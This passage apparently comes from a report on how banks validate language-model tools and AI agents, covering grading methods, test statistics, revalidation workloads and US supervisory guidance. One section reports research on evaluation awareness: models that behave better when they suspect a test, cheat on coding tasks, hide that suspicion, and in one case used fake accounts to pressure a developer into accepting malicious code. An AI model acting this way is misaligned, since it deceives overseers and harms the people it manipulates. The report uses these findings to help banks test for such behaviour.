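People could do all the grading, but at great expense. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore list several automatic ways to find hallucinations, and each has a blind spot:

- **Inference:** A classifier trained to compare two texts judges whether the transcript contradicts a passage of the summary. It may overlook an invented detail that the transcript neither supports nor contradicts.
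- **Repetition:** The tool summarises the call several times, and disagreement between the versions suggests invention. If the tool misreads $3,500 as $35,000 every time, the versions agree.
- **Verification questions:** A language model picks out the key facts in the summary, turns them into questions and answers the questions independently. The questions come from the summary, so they cannot reveal what it left out.

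None of the three would catch a summary that omits the customer's most serious complaint, so completeness needs its own grade. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no results for their tests, but they insist that people grade a sample of outputs to find out how often the automatic scores are wrong.

### Fitting automatic scores to human judgements

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, explain how to link the two kinds of grade. Their method is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a bank's documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. They prefer not to use another language model as the grader, because it may share the misconceptions of the model it grades and the bank would be validating one opaque model with another.

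They use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To measure whether an answer is grounded in the passages, the software compares each answer sentence aᵢ with every passage sentence cⱼ, keeps the best match and averages over the k sentences of the answer:

groundedness = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ).

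The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the three sentences of an answer have best-match scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.35. The average of 0.72 looks tolerable, but the third sentence has little support and may be a hallucination. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore also identify the lowest-scoring sentence.

These scores are less transparent than claimed. Anyone can check the cosine, but the embeddings are themselves activations of a neural network. Texts with similar wording can also score as similar when they differ in an important way. *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that BERTScore, a related measure, may rate two software test cases as near-identical when their steps come in a different order. "The bank refunded the fee" and "the bank never refunded the fee" could also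 score as near-identical, despite their opposite meanings.

One proposed completeness score can rate an answer that leaves out half the information the same as a complete one. Sudjianto and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn the information in the passages into the information in the answer, but they approximate it by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. If two passage sentences are a distance of 1 apart, an answer that copies both has a true distance of 0, and an answer that states one of them twice has a true distance of 0.5. The approximation gives 0.5 for both.

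Whatever the score, a bank has to know what a value of 0.72 means to a person. Sudjianto and colleagues calibrate in two stages, which might run as follows:

1. People grade a sample of answers as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. A logistic regression converts the automatic score into the probability that a person would accept the answer. If the log-odds are −6 + 10 × score, a score of 0.72 means a 77% chance.
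3. People grade a second sample of, say, 99 answers. For each one, the software records 1 minus the probability that the regression gave to the grade the person actually chose. A high value means an unexpected grade.
4. For 90% coverage, the software sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
5. For each new answer, the software keeps every grade that has a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

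The answer with a 77% chance of being acceptable keeps only the grade "acceptable", since "unacceptable" has a 23% chance. An answer with a 55% chance of being acceptable keeps both grades, so a person should review it.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible values that contains the true one at least a guaranteed share of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the language model works. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the grade a person would give.

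### Limits of the coverage guarantee

The guarantee is an average over all answers, and the error rate can be much higher among those graded automatically. Suppose the software grades 10,000 answers, keeping both possible grades for 4,000 and a single grade for the other 6,000, which no person checks. A set with both grades always contains the right one, so if coverage is exactly 90%, all 1,000 errors fall among the 6,000, and one in six of those grades is wrong.

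Coverage can also be high when the test is useless. If 5% of answers are unacceptable, software that marked every answer "acceptable" would cover 95% of cases but catch no bad answers. A bank can avoid this by setting a separate threshold using only the unacceptable answers. For 90% coverage, it needs at least nine of them, which would mean grading about 180 answers. A threshold based on only nine would still vary widely from sample to sample.

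The guarantee also no longer holds when customers start asking about something new. It applies to the grade a person would give, not to whether the answer is true, so if reviewers regularly overlook wrong interest rates, the calibrated scores won't reflect those errors either. Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that a small or uniform group of graders limits the method. They illustrate it with example plots, not measured error rates.

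Published comparisons of automatic graders with people give mixed results, and none of those cited here is about banking. *Gravity Well Echo Chamber Modeling With An LLM-Based Confirmation Bias Model* (2025) compared the scores that OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a person gave to pairs of Reddit comments. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.35 for one property of the comments and 0.57 for another. These figures come from only 20 and 40 items.

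Small samples are common because human grading is slow. *ProactBench* (2026) checked the grader GPT-5.4 with unusual care, choosing the statistics in advance and measuring how far the human raters agreed with each other, but it used only 60 items. If a grader agreed with people on 51 of 60 items, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate would run from about 74% to 92%.

A bank can choose whether its grader errs toward strictness or leniency. *Dr-CiK* (2026) selected language models meant to reject borderline outputs, and in nearly all comparable held-out cases they either agreed with the human majority or were stricter. A strict grader suits a filter that sends doubtful summaries to a person, but it will overstate the failure rate, so a validator estimating that rate has to correct for false alarms.

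### Rewordings and weak regions

Perturbation tests partly make up for the shortage of correct answers, because a validator can know that two outputs should match without knowing what either should contain. In the summarising tool, replacing "charge" with "fee" throughout a transcript should not change the meaning of the summary. In a system that retrieves documents, reversing the order of the passages should not change the meaning of the output.

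Validators should count the answers that change between right and wrong, as well as comparing averages. Suppose a tool answers 460 of 500 questions correctly, and 455 after validators add spelling mistakes to the questions. Accuracy falls only from 92% to 91%. But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, the spelling mistakes changed the result for 11% of the questions.

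Sudjianto and colleagues add harder tests, in which validators plant contradictory or misleading statements among the passages or ask about subjects that the documents don't cover. When asked about those subjects, a good system responds that it cannot answer.

To find weak regions, they first need questions on every subject. Their software computes embeddings for the documents, compresses them into fewer dimensions, sorts the documents into clusters by topic and samples from each cluster. A language model then writes questions about the sampled documents, ranging from simple facts to questions that combine several sources. The validators score the answers by topic, by type of question and by both together. An invented example shows why the combination matters:

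| Topic | Simple questions correct | Multi-step questions correct | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 784 of 800 (98%) | 192 of 200 (96%) | 97.6% |
| Mortgages | 776 of 800 (97%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | 93.8% |
| All | 97.5% | 88.5% | 95.7% |

Although the overall score is 95.7%, almost one in five answers to multi-step mortgage questions is wrong. The bank could improve the documents on mortgages or send these questions to staff.

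Searching many small groups will also turn up weak regions that are not real. If every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong and validators looked at 100 groups of 20 answers, about seven or eight groups would have an error rate of 15% or more by chance. Validators should retest the suspicious groups with new questions. A group with no errors is also weak evidence, since 20 correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

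Sampling evenly across topics also distorts the overall failure rate. Suppose a rare topic makes up 20% of the test but 1% of real questions, and the tool fails on 10% of that topic and 1% of everything else. The failure rate is then 2.8% on the test but about 1.1% in real use. To correct this, validators have to weight each topic by its share of real use. Inaccurate clusters, which Sudjianto and colleagues name as a limitation, are harder to correct because a subject without its own cluster may get hardly any questions.

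### Repeated runs

A regression returns the same 35% every time, but language models usually draw tokens at random, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask banks to document every setting that affects the draw, including those of the random-number generator. They also suggest that validators compare the development system with the one in daily use, since the two may give different results for the same prompt and settings. Luan and colleagues found when they reran failed web tasks that fixing the settings does not always help.

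When a bank cannot reproduce a model's outputs exactly, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend measuring how much the meaning of the outputs varies. Suppose validators have a model summarise one call 20 times. The wording always differs, but 17 summaries report that the customer disputes a fee and three leave it out. At that rate, a single run would have a 15% chance of revealing the omission, and five runs would have a 56% chance of revealing it at least once.

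Repeats reveal how stable the tool is on one call, but new calls are better for estimating the overall failure rate. With N calls and m runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

B/N + W/(N × m),

where B is the variance of the failure probability from call to call and W is the average variance between runs of the same call. More repeats shrink only the second term. In the extreme case, 10% of calls always defeat the tool and the others never do. Then 1,000 calls with ten runs each give a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, while 10,000 calls with one run each give 0.3 points for the same number of runs.

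### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a tool passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
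|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A bank that wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the bank would need about 47,000 tests with no second failure. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each summary would take 2,500 hours to grade 30,000 of them, and each new version of the model would need new tests.

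An automatic grader saves most of that time but weakens the bound. If it detects only 80% of failures, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × n), so the bank needs 37,500 tests. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, people must read about 1,900 of them to confirm that nothing is wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to allow for missed failures when it used an automatic monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests. It checked the monitor against cheating that staff had found by hand, and treated the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

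The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 calls may provide little more evidence than 300 tests. Calls from last year give no bound for calls about a product that the bank launches next month, just as a back-test during a pause in repayments could not show how borrowers would behave afterwards. The bound also does not apply when somebody looks for an input that makes the model fail, such as a money launderer who tries different payment references and needs only one to work.

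Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a tool invents a legal threat in one of every 10,000 summaries, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will include no such case. Validators can find more failures by deliberately choosing difficult calls, such as those with several speakers or a history of litigation, but they cannot then use 3/n to estimate how often the tool fails in ordinary use.

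### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect random sample can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". A regression cannot detect testing, so the 2011 guidance had no reason to cover it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

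A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But suppose the worst case, in which it never fails when it suspects a test, fails 1% of the time when it does not, and suspects 96% of the tests but none of the bank's real work. The measured failure rate would be 0.04%, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. Of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 1,200 would be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000.

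There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness reduced it. On the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes adding a sentence to a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating, to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task that wasn't designed as a trap, so its good conduct may be limited to tests that are easy to recognize.

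Validators cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness in models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold for awareness, which requires a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

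Without that information, even specialists can disagree about what a good result means. In July 2026, during a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the investigators replayed the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

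Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Likewise, if a model seems to know it is being tested, a validator should not dismiss a failure for that reason, but should give less weight to a pass.

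### How far this matters for a bank

None of these experiments used a banking task, and the danger is probably small for most of what banks do with language models. AISI's test concerned a model's conduct, but when a tool summarises complaint calls, the likely failures are omissions and misreadings. These come more from limited ability than from choices the model might make differently if it knew it was being tested. Validators can also use recent real calls in the same format as the daily work, which are much harder to recognise as a test than artificial customers with names like "John Test".

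The concern grows when a bank gives an agent access to payments, customer records or its own code because, as the AI Security Institute points out, the potential harm increases with an agent's access and with the stakes. Such an agent may be able to break a rule to finish its task, as models did in the tests where they cheated, and the bank needs to know whether it would do so when unobserved. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity to counter evaluation awareness. Few banks have that access to a vendor's model.

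A bank can still measure the effect through the ordinary interface by running the same 1,000 cases with and without a sentence announcing a test, as peralice did. Finding no difference would be only partly reassuring, because a model that recognised the test in both versions would give the same result.

Checking live work gives better evidence. Suppose reviewers find ten failures in 1,000 test cases and 25 in a random sample of 1,000 cases the agent handled for customers. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times. The customers' cases may have been harder, so the reviewers should run them through the test system. If the agent fails on far fewer of them there, and repeated runs rule out ordinary variation, the bank should investigate both the test setup and evaluation awareness before it relies on the test results again.

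## Validating larger models, more uses and faster changes

A bank may have good tests for one AI tool, such as one that summarises complaint calls, but too few staff to run them on every AI tool and repeat them after every change. People often call this a problem of scale, but "scale" has several meanings, and each makes a different part of validation harder.

| What grows | Example | Practice under strain |
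|---|---|---|
| Parameters in a model | Three in the default regression, 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 | Review of conceptual soundness |
| Uses built on one model | One language model summarises calls, drafts credit memos and screens payments | Inventory and approval |
| Frequency of change | A vendor updates the model every three months | Annual review and revalidation |
| Outputs per day | 20,000 summaries | Human review and ongoing monitoring |

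More parameters make a model harder to interpret, but they don't increase the number of output tests it needs. Passing 300 tests without a failure rules out a failure rate above 1% for a model of any size. The number of outputs matters more. At a 1% failure rate, a tool that writes 100 summaries a day produces one bad summary a day, while a tool that writes 20,000 produces 200. Reading all 20,000 at two minutes each would take more than 80 people, so reviewers can check only a sample.

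### Inventories, workloads and staff

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) reports that small banks had an average of 58 models in their inventories, medium-sized banks 132 and large banks 365. These averages exclude the largest outliers, including six large banks with 1,205 to 3,774 models. RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk managers, mostly at North American banks, and found a mean of 175 quantitative models. In *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a Risk.net study of 44 banks, inventories ranged from 25–74 models to 2,500–4,999.

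Deloitte warns that such counts are hard to compare, because one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a model and another may count each part of it. Language models make comparison even harder, because a model with 200 uses could be listed in the inventory as one entry or as 200.

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which draws on the consulting firm's survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reports that the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year. About 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation over the following year.

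Staffing has not kept up. RMA found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. In a survey by the financial industry association ProSight (2026), banks of all sizes reported a shortage of validation staff. Three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey assigned less than 5% of their validation staff to AI models. Part of the problem may be how banks use the staff they have. According to Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance.

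McKinsey estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. But in Deloitte's survey, only 26% of banks said automation had made validation significantly more efficient, and 36% said it had made no difference.

These workload figures probably leave out much of the AI in use. ProSight found that 59% of institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. Forty-two percent of respondents said they never validated the systems in that inventory, and 44% did not monitor or test individual uses of AI.

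### Reviewing the base model once

When a bank uses the same language model for several purposes, it can review the shared base model once and validate each use separately. This saves validators the time of investigating the model from scratch for every use.

| Review of the base model | Validation of each use |
|---|---|
| The developer's test results and published research | Accuracy on the bank's own documents |
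| Weaknesses, such as errors with dates or in some languages | Whether those weaknesses matter for this task |
| Security, data protection and contract terms | Prompt, document search and filters |
| How the vendor announces changes | Human review and the consequences of an error |

If the base review takes 30 working days and validating each use takes 10, doing the base review once and validating 200 uses takes 30 + 200 × 10 = 2,030 working days. Repeating the base review for every use would raise the total to 8,000.

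McKinsey argues for approving and risk-rating each use of a model separately, since the same model may both draft internal emails and help decide on loans. A single rating for the model could understate the risk of its most serious use.

The danger of the split is that owners of the 200 uses may assume the base review also clears their own tools. A high average score on general tests is weak evidence that a model can answer multi-step questions about a bank's mortgages. The base review is more useful as a list of weaknesses that each validator should test for. A bank also has to notice when a use changes. If staff start sending customers summaries that validators approved for internal reading, errors have different consequences and the old approval should not cover them.

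### 800 revalidations a year

If 200 uses share a model that the vendor updates four times a year, and the bank must revalidate each use after every update, it has 800 revalidations to do a year. At ten days each, they would take 8,000 working days, or about 36 people working full time. By comparison, a bank that validated 365 models at the frequencies in Deloitte's survey, where 39% of models were validated annually, would complete roughly 200 validations a year in total.

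Automatic regression tests can decide which of the 800 need people. The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is the loss of something that used to work, and has nothing to do with regression models. The process might run as follows:

1. When validators approve a use, they save a set of test cases and set a limit on the number of failures.
2. When a new version of the model arrives, software runs the saved cases and scores the outputs.
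3. If the failures stay within the limit, the use moves to the new version.
4. If they exceed it, the use stays on the old version, where the vendor allows this, until a person has revalidated it.

The number of saved cases determines how well this works. Assume that every use normally fails on 2% of cases, and that an update doubles the failure rate to 4% in 40 of the 800 combinations of use and update. The bank sets a limit that a use with a 2% failure rate would rarely exceed by chance:

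| Saved cases per use | Failures that trigger a review | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes missed | False alarms | Reviews by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11 or more | 26 | 14 | 31 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 29 or more | 39 | 1 | 25 | 64 |

With 1,000 cases per use, people carry out 64 revalidations instead of 800, which takes about three full-time validators instead of 36. With only 300 cases per use, a third of the harmful changes go live. A bank could also have people revalidate its 20 riskiest uses after every update, which would add at most 80 reviews.

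The calculation assumes that the automatic scores are right and that the saved cases resemble current work. If developers adjust a prompt until it passes the saved cases, passing becomes weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Validators should therefore add new cases regularly and withhold some of them from the developers. They should also compare each version with the last one that people validated. Four updates that each raise the failure rate by a fifth take it from 2% to 4.1%, although no single increase looks alarming.

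The best source of realistic cases for such tests is a log of what staff and customers have asked the tool, but Risk.net reports that a third of the banks in its study kept no logs for generative AI models.

### Models that belong to a vendor

A bank decides when to change a model it built itself, but it usually has little control over updates to a vendor's model and no access to its training data or weights. Benchmarking and sensitivity analysis can partly make up for this lack of access because they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

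| What the bank lacks | Partial substitute | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Benchmark the model against others on recent documents from the bank | Whether older test cases were in the training data, and which groups of customers the data underrepresented |
| Weights | Change one fact or phrase at a time and compare the outputs | Which part of the model causes an error, and how it treats inputs nobody tried |
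| Control over updates | Rerun saved cases on a schedule as well as after announced changes | What the vendor changed, and when it will withdraw the old version |

The scheduled reruns matter because a vendor can change a filter or setting without renaming the model. The bank may then see only that the model's summaries have become worse from one day to the next.

Banks already use these substitutes. In RMA's survey, roughly 65% of respondents made up for poor vendor transparency by benchmarking, consulting published research, monitoring performance more closely or limiting how they used the model.

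Better disclosure would help more, but banks have little power to demand it. ProSight reports that 88% of institutions outsource some part of the model lifecycle, and only 2% of respondents said vendors did very or extremely well at describing the black-box components of their models. Yet 96% had not ended any vendor relationships over such deficiencies in the past three years. ProSight attributes this to the cost of building models in-house, which can be too high for banks.

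In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, nearly half of the UK financial firms using AI only partly understood it. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, made up 17% of uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

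The regulators published a new edition in October 2026. By then 86% of firms had adopted AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Of the most important systems, 53% involve third-party AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure of a third, which covered all uses, but it shows that firms rely on outside suppliers for more than minor tasks.

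### One error in many uses

Uses that share a model also share its errors. After an update, for example, a model might read 03/04/2026 as March 4 instead of April 3. The bank might then miss deadlines for answering complaints, miscalculate how long borrowers have been in arrears and overlook a series of suspicious payments. Validators may have rated each of these uses separately without considering that they could all fail in the same week.

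A standard formula shows why adding more uses does not spread this risk. If each of n uses has a probability p of failing in a given month, and the failures of any two uses have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share that fails is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With a failure probability of 1% and no correlation, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points for 200 uses and 0.2 for 2,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is 3.2 points in both cases. Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of uses grows.

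Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System, prove a related result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. When AI agents share a foundation model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that remains however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this floor, and that institutions have to limit their shared dependence on one model beforehand.

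That conclusion is strongest for agents that act on their own. Nagaraj and Lee's results on detection concern irreversible harm and assume that no review can stop the action in time. This may be true of an agent that sends payments, but not of a tool whose summaries a person reads before they are used. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it does not show how large the floor is for any real bank.

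A bank could gather some evidence of its own by running regression tests after each update and counting how many uses get worse together. If the correlation is high, the bank could move some critical uses to a second base model. This would help only if the second model made different mistakes, which the bank could check by running both models on the same cases. The bank would also have another base model to review.

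Sharing a model also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the error with dates in one use, validators know which other uses to check, as long as the inventory records which model and version each use depends on.

Concentration extends beyond individual banks. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that, in the 2024 UK survey, the three largest outside providers had market shares of 33% to 73%, depending on the type of service. The Bank of England has since asked its AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and firms, to examine the risks of relying on a few model providers.

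### AI agents as validators

Banks short of validators could give some validation work to AI agents. So far, banks mostly use AI for simpler tasks. Among the banks in Deloitte's survey that use AI, 40% use it in model risk management, commonly to write reports, write code or take minutes.

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (2025), Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan of the card company Discover Financial Services had one group of agents build models on public datasets and a second group validate them. One validating agent compared the documentation with a modeling guide, another retrained the model to see if the results matched, a third assessed its assumptions and most important inputs, and a fourth altered the test data. A "judge" agent reviewed their work, and a sixth agent wrote it up. A person assigned every task and corrected the agents when they got stuck.

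The altered data exposed real weaknesses. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were truly fraudulent or in default.

| Model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, altered data | Precision, original data | Precision, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 54.1% |
| Loan default | 93.4% | 79.1% | 97.2% | 52.2% |

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the fraud model's problem. Only 0.17% of the transactions were fraudulent, so a model that flagged nothing would have been 99.8% accurate.

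The validation of a third model, for credit card approvals, was less convincing. The model scored about 99.9%, and altering the data barely changed the result. Okpala and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had captured the patterns well. An experienced validator would more likely suspect that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs, especially because the prepared data included counts of each applicant's good and bad debts. The most influential inputs included whether the applicant had a work phone and whether they had a mobile phone, which could hardly predict default that accurately.

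The paper also says that 78% of the loans defaulted, which cannot be right. The model found 72.4% of the defaults. If 78% of the loans had defaulted, it would have misclassified at least 0.276 × 78%, or about 22%, of all loans, and its accuracy could not have exceeded about 78%. The reported accuracy of 93.4% fits only if about 22% of the loans defaulted, so the description has the labels swapped. It is unclear whether an agent or a person made the mistake, but the agents that reviewed the work and the researchers who checked every output all missed it.

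Okpala and colleagues estimate a 1% to 10% chance that an output will not meet expectations. If that applied independently to each of the six agents, 6% to 47% of validations would contain at least one such output. The experiments did not include deliberately faulty models, so they cannot show how often the agents would catch a fault. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are far weaker than today's.

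Later work with planted faults gives a better idea of detection rates, though for a different task. Sheshadri and colleagues asked an agent to find hidden behaviors in language models, and it succeeded in fewer than 60% of runs, even with the best extra tool.

### Checking the validating agents

An agent that validates models is itself an opaque AI system, so the bank has to validate it too. If the bank uses another agent for this, it then has to validate that agent as well, as the judge agent in the Discover experiment shows.

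A bank can avoid an endless chain of validators by testing the agent on models whose faults the bank already knows. Validators could prepare 60 models with planted faults, such as swapped labels, a frozen data feed or an input that reveals the outcome, and mix them with 60 sound ones. If the agent found 54 of the 60 faults, its true detection rate for faults of this kind would probably lie between 80% and 95%. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The agent's results on the sound models would show how often it raises false alarms. Validators would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's base model changed.

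The agent should also run on a different base model from the tool it checks, since the two might otherwise make the same mistakes. Even then, the bank should measure how often they do.

Effective challenge requires the standing to get a model changed, so good detection rates would not be enough. Only a person can refuse to approve a model and answer to the board for that decision. Banks seem to accept this, since Risk.net reports that few let an AI judge sign off on generative AI tests by itself.

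Banks also need to test their human reviewers. According to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one in five banks in the Risk.net study used tools to monitor how well human review of generative AI works, although four of the six global systemically important banks that answered did. A bank could test its reviewers by mixing a few faulty validation reports with genuine ones and counting how many of the faulty ones they reject.

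## What supervisors require, and the safeguards accepted when explanation falls short

When validators cannot fully explain a model, whether the bank may use it depends on its supervisors. Their rules differ by country and type of AI.

### The US guidance of April 2026

Three agencies issued the guidance that replaced SR 11-7: the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as FIL-15-2026. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as boosted trees or a small neural network that predicts default. It excludes language models that write text and agents that act on their own. A footnote leaves the choice of controls for these to each bank's own risk management.

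The footnote does not define "generative", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers some systems. For example, a bank might use a language model to read a loan file and return only a probability of default. Its developers built it to generate text, but the bank uses it as an ordinary scoring model. A cautious bank would follow the guidance anyway.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A value-at-risk model run in a spreadsheet would still count, because it relies on statistical theory.

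For models within its scope, the guidance ties a bank's effort to materiality, which depends on how much business relies on a model's output and what the output is for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, listing it and watching for changes may be enough. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, examiners could not criticise a bank merely because its validation of a mortgage model departed from the guidance, but they could act if the model's errors led the bank to lend so recklessly that it endangered its capital.

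The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on AI outside the guidance, the usual first step towards new guidance. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. They have been consulting on the related subject of third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

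### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that covers much of what the April guidance left out. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law calls artificial intelligence, together with its promise and potential, rather than machines that surpass people. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest.

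The OCC suggests that a bank could strengthen its controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance would probably not count the rules-based agent as a model.

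The framework covers model risk management only briefly. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC considers certain existing principles "instructive" and lets banks adapt how often and how independently they check a system to how fast it changes, how random its outputs are and how far it depends on a vendor. The factors for classifying a use include explainability and whether a decision can be reversed. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, so it does not make explanation a condition of use.

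Banks are not expected to assess themselves against the OCC's framework for examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers. The umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, a Reuters report by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), describes three top US regulators questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

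Opinions differ on whether questions are enough. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need without new rules. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI for themselves. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

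### Other countries' rules on unexplained models

Few supervisors elsewhere forbid a model just because nobody can explain its working. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | May a bank use a model whose working it cannot explain? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes. The guidance accepts other evidence and is not enforceable |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but the lack of explainability adds to the model's complexity rating |
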